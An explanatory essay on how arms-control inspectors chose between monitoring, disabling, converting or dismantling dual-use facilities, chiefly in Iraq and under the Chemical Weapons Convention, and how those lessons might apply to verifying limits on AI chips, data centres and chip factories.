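# Monitoring or dismantling dual-use facilities: how verification regimes choose, and what it means for AI data centres and chip factories

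## Dual-use facilities and what inspectors can do with them

A dual-use facility is a site whose equipment or staff skills can serve both permitted civilian work and work that a treaty or United Nations resolution prohibits. One example is a site with a fermenter, a closed steel tank in which micro-organisms grow in a warm, stirred broth. The same tank can grow yeast for animal feed or anthrax bacteria for a biological weapon. Vaccine plants are also dual-use, as are many pesticide factories and any plant that enriches uranium for power reactors.

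Governments that want to stop prohibited work at a dual-use site can destroy the site, or leave it standing and send inspectors to monitor it. Destroying it deprives the country of the vaccines or fertiliser it makes, but leaving it standing lets the owner keep the ability to do the prohibited work.

Most of the practical experience of inspecting dual-use facilities comes from four inspectorates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian programmes to weapons. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 until its inspections ended in 1998. Its successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), inspected Iraq from November 2002 until the war began in March 2003. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical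 Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons.

Iraq built Al Hakam, a complex in the desert south-west of Baghdad, in 1988 to make biological weapons, but also used its fermenters for civilian production. When UN inspectors first saw the site in 1991, Iraq was using equipment that had made warfare agents to produce, or try to produce, yeast for animal feed, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003). Iraq presented Al Hakam as an ordinary factory and kept enlarging it until 1995. By Iraq's own figures, the plant made forty to fifty tonnes a year of a bacterial insecticide powder, using a process that could produce anthrax with minor modifications, according to UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological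 agents in bulk, and samples that UNSCOM took the next year from a dumping site at Al Hakam contained elevated levels of anthrax spores.

UNMOVIC never fully settled whether the animal-feed plans were only a cover story or whether Iraq also meant Al Hakam to do civilian work when the army did not need it. Al Hakam was dual-use either way, because the definition depends on what a site can do rather than what its owner intends.

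### Five options, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

The mildest option is *monitored operation*, in which the facility keeps running while inspectors check that it does only permitted work. UNSCOM took this approach with the Al-Kindi veterinary vaccine company, even though fermenters from Al-Kindi had been used to make warfare agents at Al Hakam. Because the facility stays intact, an owner who wants to cheat doesn't have to rebuild or repair anything first.

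Under *monitored shutdown*, also called a freeze, the owner switches the facility off but leaves it intact, and inspectors check that it stays off. Al Hakam spent its last months in this state. In December 1995 UNSCOM had all activity there stopped, including laboratory work and report writing, and had the production buildings sealed. It also banned moving any equipment, whether or not it had been used in the weapons programme. To reverse a freeze, the owner has to break the seals, which takes minutes but is hard to hide.

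*Disablement* means removing or damaging parts so that restarting takes months, while the facility still stands. One example is the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al-Dawrah, where Iraq had made botulinum toxin. UNSCOM had the plant's air-handling system disabled, which a plant working with dangerous microbes needs to keep them inside. UNSCOM left the steam generator, water plant and sewage treatment in place because it considered the building harmless without the air-handling system.

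*Conversion* means permanently altering a former weapons facility for civilian use and inspecting it afterwards. An agricultural research centre at Al-Fudhaliyah, where Iraq had produced aflatoxin (a fungal poison) in 1990, became a state company for water research in the mid-1990s and stayed under monitoring. Iraq's own switch to yeast production at Al Hakam in 1991 was not conversion, because the fermenters were still just as suitable for producing anthrax.

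*Dismantling* means destroying or removing equipment so that the owner would have to rebuild the capability. Iraqi workers dismantled Al Hakam in June 1996 under UNSCOM's supervision. They blew up every building, wrecked several hundred pieces of equipment and embedded them in concrete, and removed the water, sewage and electrical systems (United Nations, 1996).

In practice, inspectors apply these options to pieces of equipment as much as to whole sites. At Al-Dawrah they disabled the building, sent about forty pieces of equipment to Al Hakam for destruction, and tagged the remaining fermenters, centrifuges and freeze driers to keep track of them. Even at Al Hakam they spared some air conditioners and chillers, and planned to tag and track the more important dual-use items. They decided what to do with each item mostly by the part it had played in weapons work.

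The ranking also covers only equipment. None of the five options, including demolition with explosives, removes what people know. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had kept Al Hakam running partly to preserve its production know-how.

### Declaration, inspection, judgement, response

Whichever option governments choose, they need a way to check whether the owner has complied. A verification regime is the set of rules and institutions for doing this, and it has four parts.

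Inspection begins with a state's declaration of its relevant sites, equipment and materials. UN Security Council *Resolution 687 (1991)* gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything prohibited. Iraq's first declarations, in April and May 1991, listed no biological facilities. Once inspectors have verified a declaration, it becomes the baseline against which they judge later changes.

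A false declaration can still be useful to inspectors. Tucker (1996) gives an example from his time as an UNSCOM inspector in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. Iraq claimed that only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme. UNSCOM noticed that the list had senior officials and technicians but hardly any middle managers, concluded that people were missing, and eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

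The Security Council let inspectors visit the sites Iraq declared and any others they designated. An exchange of letters in May 1991 specified that they could visit without notice or refusal, take photographs and samples, conduct interviews, copy documents and use remote-controlled monitoring equipment. Tucker described the result as the most intrusive international inspection regime ever put into effect. The regime resulted from Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, and UNMOVIC wrote in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that it was unlikely to be a blueprint for future regimes.

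Somebody then has to judge what the findings mean. In Iraq, UNSCOM and the IAEA reported on the technical facts, and the Security Council, a political body, had to agree that Iraq had met all its obligations. Iraq disputed the technical findings too. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, attributed UNSCOM's refusal to accept Iraqi claims to incompetence and bias.

The response is whatever follows from the judgement, and without one a regime can detect a violation but do nothing about it. The Security Council offered Iraq a reward for a favourable judgement: the ban on buying Iraqi goods would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed the required actions. Iraq accepted the inspection rules of May 1991 only after heavy pressure from the Council, which by Tucker's account included an implicit threat of renewed military action.

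### The two tasks in Iraq

Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War, and it contained two different jobs for the inspectors.

One was disarmament. Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless", under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the facilities for making them. The IAEA was to take custody of all weapons-usable nuclear material and remove it. Destruction and removal correspond to dismantling, while "rendering harmless" is broad enough to cover disablement, which allowed UNSCOM to leave the building at Al-Dawrah standing.

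The inspectors' other job was to monitor what remained. Iraq had to promise never to acquire the prohibited items again, and the UN Security Council asked for plans for "ongoing monitoring and verification" of that promise. It approved the plans in October 1991, in Resolution 715. The inspectors would now use cameras, tags and repeated visits to check that permitted facilities, such as vaccine plants and pesticide lines, were not used for weapons work.

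The Council allowed forty-five days to draw up a disarmament plan and another forty-five after its approval to carry it out, but set no end date for monitoring. Many Council members and inspectors assumed that UNSCOM's work would last perhaps a year. But destroying the chemical agents and munitions alone took a dedicated team around three years. Tucker found in 1996 that discovery, destruction and monitoring, in theory successive phases, were happening at the same time.

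### Confirming a fact and confirming an absence

The two tasks require different kinds of proof. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998), inspectors had to verify "positively" that prohibited weapons that had existed were gone, and "negatively" that nobody was making such weapons at facilities that could produce them.

If inspectors watch a crew fill a fermenter with concrete, they don't have to return later to confirm that it happened. UNSCOM could add up facts of this kind. Between 1991 and 1997, it supervised the destruction of over 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and unfilled, and 690 tons of chemical warfare agents.

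If the fermenter keeps running, inspectors have to confirm that it never makes anthrax. A visit covers only the day it takes place, but the claim also has to hold between visits and for every other tank in the country that could do the same work. No number of innocent batches can prove the claim, because a single prohibited batch would disprove it. Monitoring can make it likely that a violation would be detected, but it has to continue indefinitely.

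This favours dismantling somewhat, but the advantage is limited. Inspectors can confirm the destruction of particular items as a positive fact, but confirming that all of them were destroyed means establishing a negative, that none are left anywhere. That conclusion is only as reliable as the baseline inventory.

Iraq made the difficulty much worse in the summer of 1991 by destroying a large part of its arsenal with no inspectors present, including, by its own account, about two thirds of its operational missile force. UNSCOM later accounted for major items such as the imported missiles and their launchers. It could not do the same for warheads, propellants or biological agents, because Iraq would not or could not produce the records. In April 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, still thought the disarmament work might take a relatively short time if Iraq supplied the missing evidence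 (United Nations, 1998). UNMOVIC was later more pessimistic, writing that "proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections."

An owner can also rebuild a dismantled facility. When UNSCOM levelled Al Hakam, it left the roads intact so that inspectors could keep returning to check that nothing was being rebuilt. A dismantled site therefore still needs monitoring, but much less than a working fermentation hall does, because a visitor can see at a glance that a flattened site without water or power is idle.

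### Chips, data centres and chip factories

The counterpart of the fermenter in artificial intelligence is the *AI chip*, a processor built for the very large numbers of parallel calculations that AI models require. A *data centre* is a building that houses many of these chips, along with the power supply, cooling and network links they need to work together. The largest hold tens of thousands of chips or more.

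These chips do two main kinds of work. In *training*, they produce a model by processing enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step until it performs well. This takes weeks or months for the largest models. In *inference*, they run a trained model, for instance to answer a question or write software. Some chips suit one job better than the other, but many can do both. If states agreed to forbid training above a certain size but allow inference, a large data centre would be a dual-use facility in the full sense, and its owner could break the agreement by loading different software.

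A *chip factory*, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It is one step further removed from AI training than a data centre, because it supplies the equipment but does no training itself. Iraq's State Establishment for Heavy Engineering Enterprises was a rough equivalent. It built the tanks in which Al Hakam stored its warfare agents and, after 1991, new fermenters for the same site. UNSCOM placed the establishment under monitoring and did not designate it for destruction.

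## How inspectors decide what to destroy and what to keep

UNSCOM kept the Al-Kindi vaccine company running and blew up Al Hakam, although Al Hakam had made warfare agents in Al-Kindi's fermenters. No general rule explains both decisions. Inspectors and governments have argued each case separately, mostly using the same few arguments.

### The case for keeping a facility

The most obvious argument for keeping a facility is its civilian value. A vaccine plant protects livestock, and a poor or isolated country may be unable to replace it. After seven years under embargo, Iraq complained in a letter now in the United Nations archives that UNSCOM had made "arbitrary decisions" to destroy civilian factories and instruments when Iraq couldn't buy new ones.

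The reply is that inspectors should count only the civilian value a facility already delivers. *Iraq to Face Unyielding UN Security Council* (Aita, 1992) reports that Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, said none of Iraq's missile machinery had ever been part of a civilian capability. If an owner thinks of a peaceful use only when the inspectors arrive, destroying the equipment removes a possible industry, not an existing one. This argument is weaker for a plant like Al-Dawrah, which had made foot-and-mouth vaccine.

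States also claim a right to peaceful industry. Members of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, on condition that they keep their pledge not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. But a right to an industry doesn't entitle a state to any particular machine. Iraq lost its equipment for making longer-range missiles but could still build missiles with ranges up to 150 kilometres. In practice, a state that hasn't been defeated is in a stronger position to claim the right. Iran, for example, kept enriching uranium under its 2015 nuclear deal, within limits and under inspection.

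Know-how survives demolition. If the engineers can rebuild, destroying their equipment gains less time than it appears to. However, a working facility preserves know-how even better. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes one of Iraq's missile programmes as primarily a way to keep engineers employed on techniques that they could later use to rebuild the banned programmes. Engineers can also know less than outsiders fear. In March 1993, UNSCOM's first missile monitoring team judged that Iraq's missile research centre would need several years to design and test even an unguided rocket ready for mass production, even if it had all the materials and equipment it wanted. The former UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter quotes the team's report in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000).

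A more practical argument is that inspectors can watch a site they know about, while an owner who loses it may rebuild somewhere they don't know about. Iraq hid equipment that it expected to lose. In July 1991 it ordered its major missile establishments to load their most important tools, dies and parts onto eleven trucks, according to a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) account of the missile programme that draws on UNSCOM's reports. Most of the tooling for banned missile engines escaped destruction that month.

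But monitoring a site doesn't guarantee that its owner will follow the rules. In 1993 and 1994 Iraq secretly tried to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scud missiles, using staff and facilities that UNSCOM was monitoring. It admitted in October 1995 that it had ordered one of its missile facilities to start the work. Ritter, who views the monitoring more favourably, points out that UNSCOM uncovered secret deals for missile technology with Russia, Ukraine and Romania before they came to anything. He maintains that all of them served a permitted missile, the Al Samoud. Even if he is right about those purchases, the gyroscope project went on for a year or more while UNSCOM was monitoring the staff and facilities involved. Keeping a known site open also does not stop its owner from building a second one in secret.

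Finally, supporters of monitoring argue that governments accept it more readily than demolition. This seems plausible for a state that is negotiating freely, since it gives up less. Iraq, however, accepted demolition first. According to the chronology in the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, it started destroying the disputed missile equipment in March 1992 but rejected the long-term monitoring plans until November 1993. Demolition was painful but would eventually be over, while Iraq could see no end date for the monitoring.

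### The case for destroying it

Destroying a plant puts its owner further from a weapon, because replacing it takes money, machines and builders. Export controls slow the rebuilding, and each foreign purchase gives intelligence services another chance to notice it.

How much time inspectors gain by destroying equipment depends on what the equipment is. After UNSCOM had Iraq's casting chambers for solid-fuel rocket motors destroyed, Iraq restored some of them. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in March 2003 that his inspectors had destroyed two of them again and had the remains melted down or set in concrete, according to the text of his statement on Al-Bab. Iraq had needed years rather than decades to restore them, and it did much of its rebuilding while no inspectors were in the country.

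The second benefit of destroying a plant is lower cost, because inspectors no longer have to monitor it. The saving is smaller when many other sites could take over the prohibited work. UNSCOM's biological monitoring covered dozens of sites, including university laboratories, breweries and animal-feed plants, and it had to continue after Al Hakam was destroyed.

The strongest argument for destruction is that it depends less on continued access. When inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, monitoring of the factories stopped, but Al Hakam remained levelled. Ritter's confidence in monitoring also depended on access. He wrote that Iraq threatened nobody with banned weapons as long as inspections continued, but when he published this in June 2000, there had been none for eighteen months.

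### Iraq's missile machines, 1992

Early in the inspections, in November 1991, Iraq asked UNSCOM to let it keep machinery from the Badr-2000, a long-range missile it had been developing. It proposed to alter the machines and use them to make fuel tanks and rubber insulation for the oil industry, explosives for road building and quarrying, and the Ababil, a missile with a permitted range of 100 kilometres.

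Ekeus answered on 14 February 1992 with two lists, which the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) reproduces. The list for destruction included 300-gallon mixers, casting and curing chambers, a machine for rolling motor cases, a unit for filling warheads, and hundreds of drums of ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen in solid rocket fuel. The list for possible reuse was mostly ordinary workshop equipment and buildings, such as lathes, drills, milling machines and storage bunkers. Ekeus sometimes judged a building separately from the equipment in it. At the Taj al-Ma'arik plant, he wanted a tilting mechanism and cradle destroyed but was willing to consider sparing the building around them.

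Ekeus set conditions for any reuse, which was the only way Iraq could keep the machines. Reuse had to be exceptional, meet a clearly identified civilian need, leave the destruction of the missile programme unaffected, and be monitored. The last condition created a deadlock, because the monitoring would take place under Resolution 715, which Iraq had not accepted. Ekeus wrote that UNSCOM could not decide on any request for reuse until Iraq accepted the resolution clearly and unequivocally.

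A team of seven inspectors arrived on 21 February to begin the destruction. Iraq objected that it had understood the matter to be on hold until UNSCOM sent experts to examine Iraq's proposals. In a letter of 28 February, its minister of state for foreign affairs, Mohammed Said al-Sahhaf, accepted that Iraq had to destroy the missiles themselves, but saw no justification for destroying a machine that engineers could alter so that it would never again make a prohibited item. He described Iraq's proposed alterations as "absolutely irreversible".

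The Security Council rejected the letter the same day. Its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992) declared that UNSCOM alone determined what Iraq had to destroy, called the refusal a further material breach of Resolution 687, and demanded that Iraq comply. UNSCOM withdrew the team on 29 February, according to President George H. W. Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Iraq's Compliance With United Nations Security Council Resolutions*.

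Ekeus gave his reasons at a press conference on 10 March. He conceded that the machines could make civilian goods such as hospital beds, but said that "they can easily be reconverted to be used for weapons", according to Aita. The dispute was therefore about whether the alterations would last. Iraq's engineers may have had a good answer, but their government's assurances were hard to trust. That same month it admitted that it had hidden 85 operational missiles from UNSCOM, and claimed to have secretly destroyed them the previous summer. The request to make the Ababil also weakened Iraq's case, because much of the technology for short-range missiles works equally well for longer-range ones, as the journalist Alan George noted.

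Iraq gave way in late March. Press and journal reports summarised in CNS's *Iraqi Missile Abstracts* indicate that by May inspectors had overseen the destruction of most of the equipment Iraq had refused to destroy in February. A British minister told parliament on 14 May that 54 items of missile-production equipment and ten buildings had been destroyed so far (Hansard, 1992).

In letters of April and May, which the United Nations published in June 1992, Ekeus was still asking Iraq to accept monitoring. He explained in one letter that monitoring was mainly meant for items and sites that had been doing permitted work. On this view, a machine's past use matters more than what it can do, so inspectors can destroy one lathe and monitor an identical one.

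### Conversion under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a written procedure for requests like Iraq's. Its members must destroy their chemical weapons production facilities, including plants used for this purpose at any time since 1946. A member may ask to convert a plant instead, "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the conference of all members decides.

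The owner must destroy all the specialised equipment, such as the reactors used to make the weapons chemicals, and remove any building features that distinguish the plant from an ordinary chemical plant. Standard industrial equipment can stay. Afterwards the plant may not make, process or consume anything on the Convention's Schedule 1 (nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use) or Schedule 2 (chemicals with some commercial uses but significant weapons potential). It also may not make other highly toxic chemicals unless the Executive Council finds that this poses no risk.

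The Convention also requires the converted plant to be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful facility that doesn't handle Schedule 1 chemicals. This standard is much more modest than the irreversibility Iraq promised in 1992, and more realistic. A 1998 UNSCOM document, quoted by Ritter, concluded that every piece of equipment for making chemical weapons is dual-use, so no conversion could leave a working chemical plant incapable of misuse.

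For ten years after the OPCW's Director-General certifies the conversion, inspectors must have unimpeded access to the plant at any time. The Executive Council then decides what further verification the plant needs.

Fourteen countries declared 97 production facilities. By the OPCW's count, they destroyed 74 and converted 23. Conversion was meant to be an exception for cases of compelling need, so nearly one in four is a high share. Russia, whose former weapons plants often stood inside large working chemical complexes, converted the most. When Libya joined in 2004, the original deadline for conversions had passed, so the members changed the rules to let it convert its Rabta plant to make medicines.

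Conversion was easier to accept here than in Iraq because the owners had agreed to inspection before they asked to keep anything. Most had also declared their plants voluntarily. In Iraq, Ekeus was dealing with a government that wanted to keep its machines before it had agreed to monitoring.

### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The reactor had not started operating, and Iraq had placed it under IAEA inspection.

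Critics of the attack argue that it drove the nuclear programme into hiding and enlarged it. According to the Arms Control Association's chronology, the attack "reportedly" led Iraq to intensify an existing effort to acquire nuclear weapons. Using newly available Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

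The attack's effect depends mainly on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. If its leaders had already decided to build a bomb, the attack destroyed their most advanced facility and probably set them back some years. If they were only keeping the option open, the attack may have led them to decide to build one. The later record fits either account. Iraq turned to enriching uranium at sites it hid from the IAEA, and in 1990 it began a crash programme to get a weapon within a year. It still had no weapon when the Gulf War began.

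Osirak is weaker evidence against dismantling in general, because nobody gained the right to search Iraq afterwards. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors worked at the sites Iraq declared. After 1991, inspectors could also go elsewhere, and according to Ritter they had eliminated the infrastructure for making a bomb by 1995. Iraq's scientists had their knowledge in both periods. Much else had changed, as Iraq had lost a war and was under an embargo, but the comparison suggests that the danger of a hidden replacement depends heavily on what inspectors may do once the original is gone.

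### Five questions about a facility

These cases suggest a test of five questions, though no treaty lays it down as a rule and the answers often conflict.

The first test under both UNSCOM and the Chemical Weapons Convention is whether the facility took part in prohibited work. Inspectors can judge past use from evidence, without guessing at anyone's intentions. But it is a crude guide to future danger, because a factory that never did such work may have the same machines.

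*How specialised is the equipment?* A warhead-filling unit has no civilian use, while a drill has many. Destroying specialised equipment therefore does little harm to the civilian economy, and it sets a weapons programme back more because such equipment is usually harder to replace.

*How long would rebuilding take?* The value of destroying a facility depends on how much longer it would take to rebuild than to restart if left intact. During a February 1992 inspection, the director of one Iraqi missile plant said he could resume making motors for short-range rockets within six months, and inspectors saw extensive repairs under way. When the owner can recover that quickly, demolition achieves little without monitoring afterwards.

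*What is the civilian value?* Inspectors give more weight to what a facility makes now than to what it might make later, and the most weight to products the country can't buy elsewhere. Iraq's oil-industry tanks, for example, were only a proposal, so they counted for less.

Ritter's case for monitoring chemical plants depends on inspectors being able to see misuse. Equipment for chemical weapons works only in a particular arrangement, which he argues inspectors would readily recognise, and a useful production run needs several hundred tons of ingredients. Gyroscope work is much easier to miss, as was the danger in Al Hakam's insecticide line.

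Nearly every answer favoured destroying the Badr-2000 mixers. They came from a banned programme, had never been used for civilian work, and could have gone on making propellant under cover of the permitted Ababil. Osirak is a harder case. It had no record of weapons work and had some value for research, and inspectors were already visiting. But Iraq could not easily replace it, and Israel did not trust the inspectors to catch a diversion in time. A government with more faith in the IAEA could have given the same answers to the other four questions and left the reactor standing.

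## Telling permitted use from forbidden use

The last of the five questions, whether inspectors could see misuse, depends heavily on the technology. Inspectors can tell a battleship from a freighter by its armour and heavy guns, but a fermenter growing anthrax looks much like one growing yeast. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe used such differences to explain why states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others.

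### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe describe a dual-use technology by two properties, one of which is *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using the technology for military or civilian purposes. They judge distinguishability by the technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian versions share a development process, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert civilian equipment to military use, since quick conversion leaves outsiders less time to notice.

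When permitted use is hard to tell from forbidden use, states need more monitoring to catch a violation. They can spend more on intelligence or send inspectors closer to the equipment. But states can't judge from this difficulty how much harm those inspectors might do.

How much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check depends on *integration*, which is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread further. If states banned armed drones but allowed all others, inspectors checking a civilian drone factory might learn trade secrets about its power systems. They would also see part of the industry that supplies unarmed military drones, and an enemy could use that knowledge to bomb or sabotage the industry in a war. An inspector at a uranium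 enrichment plant learns much less about the rest of the country's armed forces.

Agreement is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart (low distinguishability) and the technology is widely used (high integration). States then need intrusive inspections to detect cheating but can't accept how much the inspectors would see. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". If a weapon is easy to recognise, states can monitor it from outside with satellites and spies, however widely they use the technology. If military use is hard to recognise but the technology has few uses, they can let inspectors in without revealing much else.

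### What the dataset shows

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They rated each one high or low on both properties and split its history into periods if the ratings changed, which produced 29 episodes. They then compared the ratings with the record of treaties and failed negotiations.

Vaynman and Volpe left out components and means of production, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, which they would rate as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. States have had little reason to limit most of these technologies, so counting the absence of treaties as evidence would have made the theory look better supported than it was.

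| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few technical obstacles. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States reached many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| Low distinguishability | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached agreements in three, by narrowing the ban or accepting intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement, on biological weapons, has no inspections. |

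The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose ratings changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well as missile bases, because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell missiles from space rockets without inspections, so US negotiators stopped demanding them, and the two governments agreed on limits.

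Satellites changed in the opposite direction. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses were using satellites for many more purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Political distrust doesn't fully explain these failures, because the same governments signed a missile treaty in 1979 and another, with intrusive inspections, in 1987. Still, better reconnaissance satellites also helped the missile talks, and each side had its own reasons for wanting weapons in space, so the comparison doesn't show how much the difficulty of telling permitted from forbidden uses mattered.

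Vaynman and Volpe ask what difference technology makes when all else is equal, and they acknowledge that the balance of power and domestic politics may matter more in some cases. They also find it hard to separate the effect of technology from that of power when victors impose terms on a defeated state. After the First World War, Germany had little choice about admitting Allied inspectors, whatever they might learn. The inspectors had to distinguish general-purpose machines from those intended for weapons, and the firm Rhein-Metall still managed to make artillery under the guise of railway development.

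Iraq was in a similar position after 1991. Its factories are therefore a good test of how distinguishability affects detection, but a poor test of whether a state would freely accept the exposure that inspections bring.

### Al Hakam's spray drier

Al Hakam's civilian work was real. Iraq showed inspectors the plant's insecticide and animal feed, and they found both professionally made, according to an article published by the Middle East Policy Council. The United Nations (2005) later reported that some of the plant's equipment had come from a facility for making single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. Inspectors could not tell what Iraq had built the plant for by looking at the fermenters or testing the products.

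The insecticide line's spray drier, which turns a liquid bacterial culture into powder, did not fit the story. Insecticide powder has to settle on crops. Tucker reports that the drier could make particles too small to settle but the right size to stay suspended in the air and travel deep into people's lungs, which is what a weapon designer wants from anthrax. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, never received a good explanation for the fine drying. Several of its sources said that the insecticide work was cover for keeping the plant's equipment and capability.

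The drier raised suspicion but proved nothing, since a legitimate factory could have chosen the wrong machine. Many inspectors also took the plant's lack of biological containment as evidence of innocence, because a Western factory would use measures such as sealed rooms and filtered air to keep anthrax away from its workers. One inspection team's report of April 1994 concluded from this that Al Hakam could not make biological weapons. That account comes from a former UNSCOM official's memoir, summarised in a draft chronology by Guthrie and Perry Robinson (2007), *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare*. The 1994 report infuriated some of the team's own members.

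They were right to object. Iraq later admitted making thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam. It had been willing to put its workers at risk, and Tucker calls the failure to see this "mirror-imaging", the assumption that other countries follow one's own safety standards.

Elsewhere on the site, the plans included more protection than animal feed required. FAS's *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, which summarises UNSCOM's 1995 findings, describes fine filters for the air entering and leaving a building that Iraq called an animal house. Iraq said the filters were meant to stop animal diseases from spreading, but UNSCOM thought they were unnecessary for feeding animals and useful for experiments with infectious agents. A potential supplier also indicated that Iraq had ordered similar filters for a laboratory building. Iraq denied this and, when inspectors asked for the ventilation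 plan, said that page had been lost. The filters helped inspectors here, but the absence of safety equipment misled them in another part of the plant, so such equipment was an unreliable guide by itself.

### How UNSCOM established the plant's purpose

Much of the decisive evidence came from outside the plant, and an inspector in the fermentation hall could not have seen it. Iraq claimed the plant would be one of the world's largest for single-cell protein, yet it had never publicly announced the project, and no foreign contractor or supplier had visited the site. Iraq had also falsified the end-user certificate for one of the fermenters, which tells an exporting country where equipment is going.

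UNSCOM also traced Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Western suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons in 1988 alone, according to Tucker, but UNSCOM could account for only 22. Iraq said that it had sent the other 17 tons to four regional clinics for medical tests and that all four had burned down in riots after the war.

The quantities made this story very hard to believe. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such medium a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them at least 85 years. The medium spoils soon after opening, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of a kilogram or less. Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, and most of it was not the type that hospitals use for diagnosis.

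Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995, a month after Iraq admitted the plant's purpose. Iraq then handed over crates of documents and other material that it said he had hidden in a chicken house. This material confirmed many of UNSCOM's suspicions.

Ekeus justified the demolition by saying the plant was dangerous because it was "especially designed for production of biological weapons", according to The Irish Times' *UN completes destruction of Iraqi germ warfare plant*. The United Nations announced that a twenty-person team from seven countries supervised the work, which took over a month and ended on 20 June 1996.

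Destroying the buildings stopped Iraq from making anything in them, but did not control how it used the equipment UNSCOM had spared. Iraq had asked to keep three of the chillers for hospitals, and UNSCOM tagged them. Iraq moved one without the required thirty days' notice and, when inspectors asked, said it was going to a factory's production lines. UNSCOM had to put a camera on the chiller, FAS reports.

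Al Hakam supports the theory's claim about detection. Distinguishability was low, and even inspectors who could go anywhere and take samples needed about four years to establish what the plant was for. The case also suggests that rating a technology can miss important evidence about a programme, because the purchases needed to run a fermenter may show what it is for even when the fermenter itself is indistinguishable from a civilian one.

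### Chemical plants that can switch back

Ekeus said in 1992 that a production line at a chemical plant could make chemical warfare agents for a month or two, or even less, and then "go back to some permitted activity". An inspector who arrived afterwards would find the plant doing what its owner had declared.

Even during a prohibited production run, inspectors can tell little from appearance. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Inspectors need samples to tell them apart. Ritter was more optimistic, but he was thinking of production on a militarily useful scale, with hundreds of tons of ingredients, while Ekeus was worried about limited batches. They can both be right, because forbidden production is easier to distinguish from permitted production when the amount a regime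 needs to catch is larger.

States nevertheless accepted intrusive inspection of chemical plants. After the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to mandatory inspections, negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention concentrated on civilian industry. Governments and companies feared that inspectors would see trade secrets or military work unrelated to chemical weapons. The negotiators solved this with "managed access", which let inspectors enter any site but allowed the owner to lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Many chemical companies already dealt with government inspectors at home, and industry helped draft the procedures.

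This fits the theory reasonably well. Chemical weapons had a narrow military role, so inspecting for them exposed few other military capabilities. Managed access also reduced the exposure of everything else.

### Missiles on both sides of 150 kilometres

In Iraq, the line between permitted and prohibited missile work was a range of 150 kilometres, so inspectors had to tell one military product from another. Vaynman and Volpe define distinguishability by the difference between military and civilian uses, which is not the distinction the inspectors had to make.

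Radar can measure how far a missile flies, so a test flight beyond a range limit can reveal a violation, as tests of Iraq's Al Samoud 2 later did. But range depends partly on how much fuel the missile carries and how heavy its warhead is, so a short test flight doesn't show the greatest distance it could reach.

The range limit helps much less inside a factory because the same machines can be used for both permitted and forbidden missiles, as in the Badr-2000 dispute. Tucker warned that Iraq could divert its legal missile factories to longer-range production and use them to explain imports of parts and materials. An inspector who identified a guidance component might still not know which missile it was for.

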